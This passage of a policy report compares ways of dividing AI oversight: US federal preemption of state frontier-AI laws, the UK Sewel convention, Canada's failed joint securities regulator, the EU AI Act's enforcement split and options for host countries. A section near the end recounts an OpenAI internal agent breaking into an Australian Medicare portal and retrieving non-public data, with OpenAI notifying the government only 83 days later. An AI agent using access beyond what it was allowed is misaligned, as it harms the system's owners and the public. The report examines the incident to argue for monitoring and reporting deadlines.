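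- A very large developer must also hire one of the licensed verifiers. For these companies the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

The low revenue threshold for large developers would cover a well-funded start-up that has trained a frontier model but sells very little. SB 53's strictest duties would not apply to that company until its annual revenue passed $500 million.

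State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules, for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A federal lawsuit over the same violation would take priority over the state's. This is a good way to share enforcement because it adds up to 50 more enforcers while keeping a single set of rules. It also avoids the commandeering problem, since no state has to take part.

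The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including one still in training. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. These terms are much clearer than those in the June order against Anthropic. But courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, so a developer with other objections might wait more than a month for a judge to hear them.

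The bill makes this procedure the only way for any part of the federal government, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department might still use export controls if it cited a different reason, such as foreign military use.

The July version of Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) said the clause was aimed at statutes like SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but the word "new" might seem to protect laws that states have already passed. If Congress means to override those laws, it should name them in the statute, because a court might give more weight to the word "new" than to a summary.

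California's proposed shutdown power might survive Section 9, because emergency shutdowns are not among the three areas Section 9 covers. The rule that federal officials must use one procedure does not mention states. A developer could still argue conflict preemption by claiming that California was bypassing a procedure Congress had carefully designed for such emergencies.

On 19 November Trahan published a new summary that replaced the ban with "floor preemption". The federal bill would override state laws that protect people less than it does and leave more protective ones in place. Politico reported, according to a summary by Lau and colleagues, that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The full text was not public by the end of November.

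### One incident, three versions of federal law

Suppose a developer discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights. New York requires a report within 72 hours and California within 15 days. Suppose also that Congress has set a federal deadline of 7 days. The table shows when each report would be due.

| Federal law | New York | California | Federal agency |
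|---|---|---|---|
| No preemption | Thursday 4 March | Tuesday 16 March | Monday 8 March |
| Floor | Thursday 4 March | Monday 8 March, if federal law gives it a copy | Monday 8 March |
| Ceiling | Monday 8 March, if federal law gives it a copy | Monday 8 March, if federal law gives it a copy | Monday 8 March |

With no preemption, the company has three deadlines and can meet them all by reporting to everyone on Thursday. A federal floor displaces California's weaker rule but keeps New York's stricter one. In practice, the company might still report to the federal agency on Thursday, since it has little to gain by withholding what it has already told New York, and the strictest state's deadline would then in effect apply nationwide.

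Under a federal ceiling, New York would receive reports four days later than under its own law. It might receive none at all unless Congress gives it the right to a copy, because its own reporting law would no longer apply. A federal floor creates the same risk for any state whose own rule it displaces, which in this example is California. Automatically sending each report to every affected state would solve this with almost no extra work for the developer, which would still write only one report.

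The FRONTIER Act's deadline is 72 hours, the same as New York's, and California may soon adopt a 48-hour one. A federal floor would let California keep the shorter deadline, but the July version of Section 9 would probably have blocked it as a new obligation.

Deciding which law is "more protective" takes more than comparing the lengths of their deadlines. The FRONTIER Act's deadline runs from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, while California's runs from discovery. The federal bill counts any loss of control as an incident, while California counts one only if it causes death or injury. A state law with a shorter deadline and a narrower definition would be stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Judges could compare the statutes as a whole, but comparing them rule by rule and keeping the stricter version of each would be fairer.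 Congress should also say who makes the comparison first, because otherwise companies will have to guess which rules apply until the courts have ruled.

### The case for one national rulebook

A developer usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere. If one large state requires a change in how companies build models, people in the other 49 get the changed model too, though they had no vote on it. National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the White House made a version of this argument in its March 2026 framework for Congress, which said states should not regulate AI development because it is inherently interstate and affects foreign policy and national security. The security concern is serious because federal officials have classified information about foreign attackers that a state regulator will rarely see, and a state could order a developer to shut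 down a model that the armed forces need.

Complying with different state laws also costs companies money. Keith reported that Matt Schruers, president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), warned at a panel discussion on 1 December that states could adopt different definitions of AI products. Schruers added that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. He thought small businesses would suffer most and might withdraw some services from states where compliance is difficult.

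These arguments apply more strongly to AI in general than to frontier models. Schruers's example of conflicting rules comes from online safety. Only three states have frontier laws, and those laws are much alike because New York and Illinois borrowed from California. They cover a handful of very rich companies, and SB 53 does not apply to start-ups without frontier models. A developer would have a much stronger complaint if it had to follow ten versions of SB 53 that each defined an incident differently.

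In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that about $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore has little to do with the cost of complying with state laws and depends instead on CCIA's own assumptions about how much those laws slow adoption and how much adoption increases output.

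A rough calculation shows how much extra output the estimate needs. Federal revenue usually comes to about 17 percent of the American economy:

$561 billion ÷ 0.17 ≈ $3.3 trillion

So preemption would have to add about $3.3 trillion to the economy over the decade. If state laws slow adoption only a tenth as much as Wagener assumes, and everything else stays in proportion, the extra revenue falls to $56 billion.

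The $600 billion estimate is also a poor guide to the effects of the FRONTIER Act. Wagener counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and considered preempting such laws generally. The FRONTIER Act would displace a few laws for frontier developers and leave rules on the use of AI in place, so it could produce only a small part of the supposed saving. The estimate also covers only tax revenue, so it leaves out the harms that a safety law may prevent. It is reasonable to conclude that preemption might help the economy, but not that letting California require incident reports would cost $600 billion.

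### The case for state authority

States have acted while Congress has not. Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania, told NPR that Congress "just takes too long" and that states see problems first. California's record supports her. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review in September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, and had a draft bill by late November. Congress held its first major vote on state AI laws in July 2025 and still had not set a federal standard 17 months later.

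State laws also give Congress something to copy. Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy". The June draft's rules for frontier AI developers appear to draw on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and the FRONTIER Act's audit clause closely follows Illinois's. Companies were already publishing frameworks under SB 53 when Congress considered requiring them nationally.

Catastrophes are too rare for state experiments to yield a useful comparison of disaster rates in, say, California and Texas. States can still learn whether developers report on time, whether officials use the reports, and what an audit costs. A federal ceiling would stop them from testing stricter reporting and audit rules. In NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, attorneys general from 36 states and other jurisdictions argue that broad preemption would weaken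 their ability to respond quickly to new risks.

A temporary ceiling does not fully answer this objection. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the June draft's term. Three years before that draft, GPT-4 had been out for a few months and no state had a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep state authority over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Schruers says preemption "for its own sake" is not the objective. Butler would accept a strong federal law that matched the best state protections, with courts resolving any direct conflicts. The two sides mainly disagree about who should regulate until Congress passes such a law, and whether states may go further afterwards. The states have the better argument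 on the first question, because blocking state laws before federal rules exist would leave developers to regulate themselves. The second question is more evenly balanced, because letting states exceed the federal standard protects against weak federal rules but does little to spare companies from complying with several state laws at once.

### The governors' proposal

The National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026), published on 22 November, proposes that the federal government handle national and international risks as companies develop AI. States, within their existing responsibilities, would govern how people and organisations use it. The proposal came from a council led by two Democrats, Wes Moore of Maryland and Josh Stein of North Carolina, and two Republicans, Mike Braun of Indiana and Spencer Cox of Utah.

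According to *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the plan also calls for independent safety reviews of advanced models and mandatory reports of serious security breaches and safety incidents. The governors want federal and state rules that avoid duplication and do not favour large companies. They asked Congress to work with the states and be careful about overriding state laws.

Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026) mocked the governors for demanding a say after conceding that government does not understand AI well enough to regulate it. The concession is awkward, but it applies to Congress too. It also supports the governors' request for regular reviews of the rules, since a legislature that expects to make mistakes needs a way to correct them.

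The governors' line between development and use is close to the one in the June draft, so they have conceded part of what supporters of preemption want. That line would give the federal government authority over most catastrophic risks. But the principles don't settle the hardest cases, such as a California shutdown order that could protect residents from a dangerous use of a model by stopping its development. The governors would also judge any preemption bill by their association's standing principles on federalism, so they could reject one that draws the same line but takes too much authority from the states.

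### After the midterm elections

The November 2026 elections made a federal ceiling less likely. From January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. Trahan's version with a floor can probably pass the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate it would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster.

President Trump could then veto it. An override needs two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, it would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. So Trahan may still need Obernolte, who could help win over enough Republicans to persuade the president that a veto would fail.

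Obernolte said on 22 November that the outgoing Congress could still pass a bipartisan measure before the end of the year. If it does not, the FRONTIER Act lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it in January. On 1 December, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and Butler did not expect one in that time. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted it would be comprehensive.

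States may move faster now that Democrats have gained full control of government in six more states and hold 30 governorships. Democrats also won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, so developers could face more enforcement of existing laws as well as new ones. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, is leaving for Congress and has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there. The California legislature returns on 7 December and may vote on the shutdown power before he takes his seat.

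## Getting one level of government's consent to another's rules

Preemption displaces a region's law whether or not the region agrees. Governments can also share a field by agreement, and they have five main ways to do it:

- **Consent motion:** a regional legislature votes to let the national legislature pass a particular law in the region's field.
- **Referral of powers:** the regions let the national legislature make law on a whole subject. Australia's states did this for company law in 2001, and each kept the right to end its referral.
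- **Matching laws:** several legislatures pass the same rules, and each enforces its own.
- **Joint regulator:** several governments set up one body and give it powers.
- **Treaty:** governments transfer the power to make law to a shared institution, as the members of the European Union have done.

These methods differ in how easily a government can back out and in what a court will enforce.

| Method | How a government can back out | What a court will enforce |
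|---|---|---|
| Consent motion | Refuse consent to the next bill | The national law, even if the region refused |
| Referral of powers | End the referral | The limits of the referral |
| Matching laws | Amend its own law | Each legislature's own law, but not a promise to match |
| Joint regulator | Repeal the law that gives the body its powers | The body's powers, but usually not a promise to take part |
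| Treaty | Leave the treaty or renegotiate it | The shared law, even against a member that voted against it |

### The Sewel convention

The United Kingdom relies mainly on consent motions. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own legislatures, which can make law on devolved matters such as health. The UK Parliament makes law on reserved matters, such as national security, but it can legally make law on devolved matters as well.

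That overlap worried members of the UK Parliament when they debated the bill that created the Scottish Parliament, because the two parliaments might take turns repealing each other's laws. On 21 July 1998 Lord Sewel, the junior minister in charge of the bill in the House of Lords, said he expected a convention to develop that Westminster would not normally legislate on devolved matters in Scotland without the Scottish Parliament's consent. In 2001 the UK and devolved governments put this Sewel convention into a memorandum of understanding, which they called a statement of political intent.

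Civil service guidance later extended the convention to bills that change the devolved institutions' own powers, according to the Scottish Parliament's *Guidance on Legislative Consent* (2025). UK ministers can also change those powers by order, but the law requires the Scottish Parliament to approve any such order. Ministers can therefore avoid a legal veto by putting the same change in a bill. A consent rule should cover every legal route to the same result.

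After Scotland's independence referendum in 2014, a commission recommended putting the convention into statute. The Scotland Act 2016 did so with the words "it is recognised" that the UK Parliament "will not normally legislate with regard to devolved matters" without the Scottish Parliament's consent. The Wales Act 2017 did the same.

### Why the courts will not enforce it

The *Miller* case of 2017 tested those words. A majority of the UK Supreme Court held that ministers needed an Act of Parliament to start the UK's withdrawal from the EU. The Scottish and Welsh governments argued that the convention then required their legislatures' consent too.

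All the judges agreed that the convention created no legally enforceable obligation. The majority gave three main reasons:

- Courts do not enforce political conventions. In a 1969 case about Southern Rhodesia, judges had already held that breaking a similar convention did not make an Act invalid.
- If Parliament had wanted a legal rule, it would have used other words than "it is recognised" and "will not normally".
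- The Bill of Rights of 1689 bars courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament.

The UK Supreme Court wrote that judges are "neither the parents nor the guardians of political conventions". The 2016 Act had made the convention a permanent feature of devolution without turning it into a legal rule.

A legislature that wants an enforceable rule would need plainer words, such as a clause that keeps an Act from applying in Scotland until the Scottish Parliament approves it. Even such a clause would give limited protection in Britain, because a later UK Parliament could repeal it.

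### How a consent motion works

The Scottish procedure has five steps:

1. The Scottish Government checks each UK government bill for provisions that concern devolved matters or change devolved powers.
2. Normally within two weeks of the bill's introduction, it sends the Scottish Parliament a memorandum that lists those provisions and usually recommends giving or refusing consent.
3. A committee studies the memorandum and reports.
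4. The Scottish Parliament votes on a motion, normally no earlier than the fifth sitting day after the report.
5. Its clerk tells both Houses at Westminster the result.

The Scottish Parliament can consent to some provisions of a Westminster bill and refuse others. It can also attach conditions, such as keeping an exemption already in the bill, but it can't consent to a bill that doesn't exist yet. If Westminster later adds something well beyond what the Scottish Parliament agreed to, a further memorandum and vote should follow.

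If consent is refused, the UK Government should normally amend the bill to remove or alter the disputed provisions, but it can also go ahead without consent. In that case, the minister is expected to explain in the House of Lords what the government did to win consent and why those efforts failed.

The two governments sometimes disagree about whether a bill needs consent. The Scottish Parliament's Presiding Officer decides whether that parliament's consent procedure applies, and ruled that it did not apply to the Trade Union Bill in 2015 or the Illegal Migration Bill in 2023. Yet *The Governance of the Union*, a 2024 report by the House of Lords Constitution Committee, lists both of the resulting Acts among laws passed without the consent of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament.

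### How often Westminster got consent

The three legislatures rarely refused consent in the convention's first two decades. By around the end of 2018, they had voted on 340 consent motions (173 in Scotland, 88 in Wales and 79 in Northern Ireland), according to IWA's *Is it time to reform the Sewel convention*. They withheld consent only nine times before 2018, according to a 2020 study quoted by SPICe Spotlight (2024), the Scottish Parliament's research blog.

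Even then, a refusal did not always stop a bill. The Lords committee lists four Acts from 2013 to 2016 that Parliament passed without the Welsh legislature's consent.

Brexit put much more pressure on the convention, because powers were returning from the EU to the UK and many of them concerned devolved matters. The European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 copied EU law into UK law. The Scottish and Welsh governments both opposed consent at first, but the Welsh legislature agreed after the UK Government made concessions. The Scottish Parliament refused on 15 May 2018, and the UK Parliament passed the bill anyway, the first time it had done so over a Scottish refusal.

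The Scottish MP Pete Wishart complained that the Commons had only 15 minutes to discuss the devolution issues, according to Senedd Research's *What happens now to the Sewel Convention* (2018). The Scottish Government responded by refusing to recommend consent to Brexit bills except in unusual circumstances, which the Institute for Government's *The Sewel Convention has been broken by Brexit* calls a "Sewel strike".

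In January 2020 the UK Parliament passed the European Union (Withdrawal Agreement) Act over the objections of all three devolved legislatures, the first time it had done so against all three. The United Kingdom Internal Market Act followed in December, again without consent from any of them. Under that Act, goods that can lawfully be sold in one part of the UK can generally be sold in the others, even where local standards are stricter. A devolved legislature can still set a stricter standard, but it may bind mainly local producers.

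The Lords committee collected rival counts of the Acts passed without consent.

| Legislature | Count from the devolved side | UK Government's count |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish Parliament | 12 | 10 |
| Senedd | 23, including early Acts that the committee added | 12 |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | No separate count | 10, leaving out periods when the Assembly was not sitting |

Nine Acts appear on both Scottish lists, and 13 appear on at least one. Four of the Northern Irish cases come from early 2024, when the Assembly had just reconvened and had no time to consider the bills.

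Alister Jack, then the Scottish secretary in the UK Government, told the committee that Westminster had legislated in devolved Scottish areas more than 200 times since 1999, including only ten times without the Scottish Parliament's consent. That is at most 5 percent overall, but all ten Acts date from 2018 or later, so the rate since then is higher. SPICe Spotlight reported in November 2024 that the Scottish Parliament had not consented to 13 of the bills in its tracker, or 16 percent.

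### Does the convention still shape bills?

Counting refusals probably understates the convention's influence. Each year, Scottish officials discuss the likely content of the UK Government's planned bills with the departments writing them. If a department drops a clause at that stage to avoid a dispute, the clause never comes to a vote. The Institute for Government, a think tank, credits the convention with giving Scotland a protected area of political autonomy. It also found that, before the 2016 Brexit referendum, the governments usually settled disputes by negotiation.

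Some of the changes made in response to objections are public. When the Scottish Parliament refused consent to parts of a welfare bill in 2011, the UK Government removed them and Scotland passed its own version. The Scottish and Welsh governments opposed the first version of the bill that became the Health and Care Act 2022. UK ministers then agreed to consult them before making regulations on medicine information systems, and both governments recommended consent.

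The convention even had some effect on Brexit legislation. The Scottish Parliament withheld consent from the first versions of bills on farming, fisheries and trade. Those bills then lapsed, and the Parliament consented to new versions in 2020.

The critics' best evidence is how UK ministers acted when they considered a bill essential. The UK Government told the Lords committee that "not normally does not mean never" and that it went ahead without consent only as a last resort. No court can check that claim, and nobody has defined when a case is not normal. Paul Anderson and Coree Brown Swan, two academics who gave evidence to the committee, thought the government increasingly treated the convention as "merely optional". McCorkindale, a constitutional lawyer, notes that courts enforce the limits on devolved legislatures, but only political safeguards protect devolution from Westminster.

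Brexit does not explain every case. The UK Government's own Welsh list includes the Energy Act 2023 and the Leasehold and Freehold Reform Act 2024. The committee thought some of the increase might have occurred because the devolved governments had begun to claim that more bills needed their consent.

On this evidence, the consent convention seems to give devolved governments real influence over a bill's details but little protection when UK ministers are determined to pass the whole bill. It would probably offer little protection against a frontier AI bill that ministers presented as urgent for national security.

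### Which AI rules would need consent

AI regulation as a whole is neither reserved nor devolved. Under the Scottish Parliament's guidance, whether a provision needs consent depends on its purpose. Broadly, it needs consent if the Scottish Parliament could achieve the same result with its own Act. A bill that only changes the law on reserved matters does not need consent for incidental effects on devolved ones.

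A clause requiring developers to let UK AISI test models for weapons risks would probably count as national security and need no consent. A clause regulating how Scottish hospitals use a diagnostic model probably would need it, since some of the health provisions in the 2022 Act did. A duty to report AI incidents that covered both developers and hospitals would be a harder case. Drafters could put the hospital duties in a separate part of the bill, so that the rules for developers would not be delayed if the Scottish Parliament refused consent.

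The question of consent has not yet arisen for UK AISI's testing, because the institute works by agreement with developers and consent motions apply only to bills. It would arise if ministers introduced the statutory testing that Narayan has declined to rule out.

### Canada's joint regulator never opened

Canada tried to create a joint regulator for securities such as shares and bonds, which its provinces regulate. The federal government first wanted a single national law, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that the draft exceeded federal powers. The court accepted that the federal government might still deal with systemic risk, meaning threats to the whole financial system.

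In 2013 Ontario, British Columbia and the federal government agreed to build a cooperative system instead, and more governments joined over the next seven years. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Pan-Canadian Securities Regulation* (2018) describes its parts:

- Each province or territory would pass the same model law for everyday securities trading.
- The federal parliament would pass a law on systemic risk and financial crime.
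- One regulator would apply both.
- A council of ministers would supervise the regulator and approve its regulations. Changes to the model law would need the votes of at least half the council, including both Ontario and British Columbia.

Quebec challenged the plan, and a majority of its Court of Appeal held that the council's votes would bind provincial legislatures. The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed in November 2018. It found that the council could only propose changes to the model law and that each legislature remained free to reject them. Even if the governments had meant to bind their legislatures, the agreement could not have done so, because ministers have no power to stop a legislature from changing its own laws.

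The plan was therefore lawful partly because no legislature had to accept it. Poirier (2020), in *The 2018 Pan-Canadian Securities Regulation Reference*, sees a conflict between this strong idea of parliamentary sovereignty and how Canadian governments now cooperate.

By 2020 seven of the ten provinces and one territory had joined, but Quebec, Alberta and Manitoba had not. The organisation preparing the regulator suspended its work on 31 March 2021. It blamed delays to the legislation while governments dealt with the pandemic, according to Insurance Portal's *Organization behind national regulator project quietly shutters operations* (2021). Investment Executive's *Provincial divides could deepen with national regulator nixed* (2021) pointed to weak political momentum and dwindling funds.

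The federal government had given that organisation $30 million. In June 2021 the House of Commons voted down another $12 million for the federal office behind the project, which closed the next year. The government dissolved the office in March 2023 but said it remained committed to the plan, according to Canada Gazette's *Order Dissolving the Canadian Securities Regulation Regime Transition Office* (2023).

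The court case took more than three years, but the governments had over two years left after winning it, so it doesn't fully explain the failure. They also had a workable alternative in Canada's passport system, under which the provinces keep their own regulators but harmonise their rules, so a company can deal mainly with one regulator. The Government of Quebec's *Minister of Finance's reaction to the suspension of activities* pointed out that every province and territory except Ontario had joined. Quebec's government could argue that matching laws already provided much of the benefit without taking away its control.

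American states that wanted a joint AI regulator would face a similar choice. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois already resemble each other, so the states could start by recognising each other's reports and audits. That would save developers some duplicate work without requiring every legislature to hand power to a new body.

### The EU's split between Commission and member states

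EU countries consented in advance to the EU's single-market laws when they ratified the treaties that let the EU make them. They do not each have to approve a new market law, and a government that votes against one must still apply it if it passes. The Council of member states can usually pass a law with the votes of 15 of the 27 governments if they represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population and the European Parliament also agrees.

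The AI Act divides enforcement between two levels. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, including their developers' use of the Code of Practice. National authorities supervise most AI systems, which are the products companies build around models.

In July 2026 the EU changed that division with an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The AI Office now has sole responsibility for a system if one company, or companies in the same corporate group, built both the system and its general-purpose model. It also supervises AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

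National authorities still supervise some AI systems even when one company built both the model and the system. These exceptions cover AI in regulated products such as medical devices, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice. They also cover certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, presents the exceptions as a limit on the AI Office's powers. The table shows how the division works in practice.

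| Product or user | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A chatbot from the company that trained the model | AI Office |
| An assistant from a sister company of the model's developer | AI Office |
| A hiring tool that a start-up builds on another company's model | National authority |
| A medical device that runs on its maker's own model | National authority |
| An unrelated employer that uses the chatbot to screen job applicants | National authority |

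In the last case, the AI Office supervises the chatbot's developer while a national authority supervises the employer. If the chatbot rejected applicants unfairly, each authority would have part of the evidence, so they would need to share it.

### What member states can still do

Each member state has one representative on the AI Board, which advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently. However, the board can't veto a fine or a recall.

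A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the office to act, but it must give reasons and evidence. The office then has up to four months to say that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. That wait may be acceptable for a paperwork breach, but it's too long when a system is already hurting people.

The AI Office must also notify a national authority before it restricts or recalls a system in that country's market, but the authority has no right to refuse. National authorities have to help with inspections, if necessary by calling in the police. Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge can check that it is not arbitrary or excessive but cannot decide whether it is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can rule on whether the AI Office's decision was lawful.

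When a company reports a serious incident involving a high-risk system to the AI Office, the office must pass the information to the country where the company or its legal representative is based. If that country is Ireland and the victims are in Portugal, the rule requires the office to inform Ireland but not Portugal. The Commission could close this gap by sending every report to each affected country.

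The EU's method has produced working rules, unlike Canada's, but some national governments acted late despite their binding consent. The Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Its recitals list the late creation of national authorities and missing technical standards as reasons. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which did not depend on 27 countries setting up authorities, took effect in August 2026 as planned.

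## Arranging oversight across borders

EU members share rules because they agreed to a treaty. Australia, Kenya and most other countries have no treaty that gives them a say over American or Chinese developers. Their people use frontier models, and the models can harm even people who have never used them, but another country's laws govern how the models are trained. A country in this position, called a host country here, has five main options.

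| Option | What it requires | Where the host has no real say |
|---|---|---|
| Market-access rules | A statute, staff to enforce it and a market developers want to keep | Training and internal use abroad, unless the law covers them |
| Testing agreement with the developer | Skilled testers and a developer willing to cooperate | Whether the model is released and whether the agreement continues |
| Reliance on the home country's tests | Trust in the home country's testers and a right to see their results | What they test for and what happens after a bad result |
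| Mutual recognition | Comparable tests and legal powers in both countries | The other country's judgement of a particular model |
| Joint body | A treaty or similar agreement, shared funding and expert staff | Decisions on which other members can outvote it |

The EU can impose market-access rules because developers do not want to lose its customers. A smaller country has less leverage. If a developer makes a profit of $15 million a year there and complying with the country's rules would cost $20 million a year, it would do better to leave. If four such countries adopted the same rules and the developer could comply once for all of them, it would spend $20 million to keep $60 million of profit, and would probably stay. Small countries therefore have a good reason to copy an existing law, even if they could write a slightly better one.

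A testing agreement gives the host its own evidence, but hiring testers does not guarantee access. New York's new testing programme will involve more than 80 researchers but will be able to analyse only what companies make public, according to UA.News' *New York State launches independent AI testing program*. A host with few testers also has to choose its tests carefully. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, recommends first identifying the decision a test will inform and the result that would change that decision.

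Relying on the home country's tests is cheapest, but CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations. CAISI also works for the American government, and NIST (2026) said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in international discussions about evaluation. Any national agency would do the same for its own country, so a host country needs a written right to see the results and ask for further tests.

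Mutual recognition can take decades to arrange. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to work towards relying on each other's inspections of drug factories, but the arrangement did not cover human medicines from every EU country until 2019. Drug regulators already had mandatory inspections to recognise, whereas American and British testing of frontier models is voluntary, so a country that recognised it would be accepting tests that a developer could refuse.

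### What the Fable 5 order meant abroad

The US export controls of June 2026 show the risk of depending on another country's models. The licence requirement covered every foreign national, so a Canadian hospital engineer needed the same licence as an intelligence officer from a hostile state.

Selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, while overseas partners in Project Glasswing had to wait. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on access for its other domestic and international partners. An allied country that wanted to use the model to protect its power grid therefore depended on talks between Anthropic and US officials. On 1 July, Anthropic announced that access to both models was restored, but didn't mention the overseas partners separately.

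Anthropic also addressed its new promises of early access and quick warnings about jailbreaks to the US government. It made no similar promise to allied governments in its announcement, and UK AISI later did not have access to Mythos 5.1.

*Fable's Return and Fallout* argued that such limits give other countries a strong incentive to develop their own frontier models or find less restrictive suppliers. Few governments could afford to develop a frontier model, and another American supplier would be subject to the same export law. Running an open-weight model on local servers would protect a country against a foreign shutdown, but the country would have to maintain the safeguards itself.

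An agreement with Washington might be a cheaper way for allies to protect their access. It could list hospitals, utilities and government agencies in allied countries that would keep access during an emergency order, or regain it at the same time as their American counterparts. The June exemption for American operators of critical infrastructure could be the model. The United States could still withdraw the exemption, but allies would know beforehand which services were likely to lose access.

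### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. It had already failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and texts. Other reports date the breach to 18 June, the date in San Francisco at the time.

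OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI searched its records for similar incidents. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The flaw had remained exploitable for 88 days after OpenAI's agent used it.

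The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September. That afternoon, someone in a minister's office had asked Services Australia whether it had involved the institute and been told that it had not.

| Period | Delay | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record, 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Monitoring agents while they run |
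| Internal record to email, 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | A legal deadline for reporting |
| Email to the AI Safety Institute, 10 to 19 September | 9 days | A national contact point that alerts the right agencies |

OpenAI therefore took 83 days to notify anyone in the Australian government, and the institute heard after 92.

At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Sam Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), and a parliament has little power to make a foreign executive attend.

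### Which arrangement would have shortened the delay?

A reporting deadline would have helped most after OpenAI learned of the breach. Counted from 12 August, New York's 72-hour limit would have required a report by 15 August, 26 days before the email, and California's 15-day limit would have required one by 27 August. But those laws require reports to American states, and California's definition of an incident would probably have excluded a breach that injured nobody. Australia needs its own deadline and a broader definition. Its government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the hearing that it would welcome this.

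A deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the first 54 days. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, which let it alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. At that speed, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach by 21 June. This is the company's own account of a single case, but it suggests the law should require monitoring as well as reports.

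A testing agreement would have helped only if it had covered internal agents and included a duty to report incidents. American tests would have helped only if American officials had learned of the breach and passed the news on. Australia's institute already had a research agreement with UK AISI, but that agreement placed no duties on OpenAI.

The best option for Australia would therefore be a national law that applies to developers doing business there. The law should cover harm that a developer's agents cause in Australia, even if the developer never sold the model, because a rule limited to products on the market would not have covered this case. Australia could enforce the law with fines or by restricting the developer's other sales. The government is planning AI safety legislation for 2027.

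The law should also set deadlines for officials. During the response to the breach, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publicise it without mutual consent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the breach in late September. A short period of secrecy may be reasonable while staff repair a flaw, but a government can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment.

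### What the institutes' network does

Australia also belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its other members are Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025. The UK is its coordinator for 2026.

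The network mainly works on how to test models. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported that the network's members agreed that tests should have clear objectives, that others should be able to repeat them, and that safeguards may work differently across languages. The members had not settled how much evaluators should disclose or how to test a whole product rather than the model inside it. After a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the network completed its first best-practice guidance, which is for outside evaluators, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

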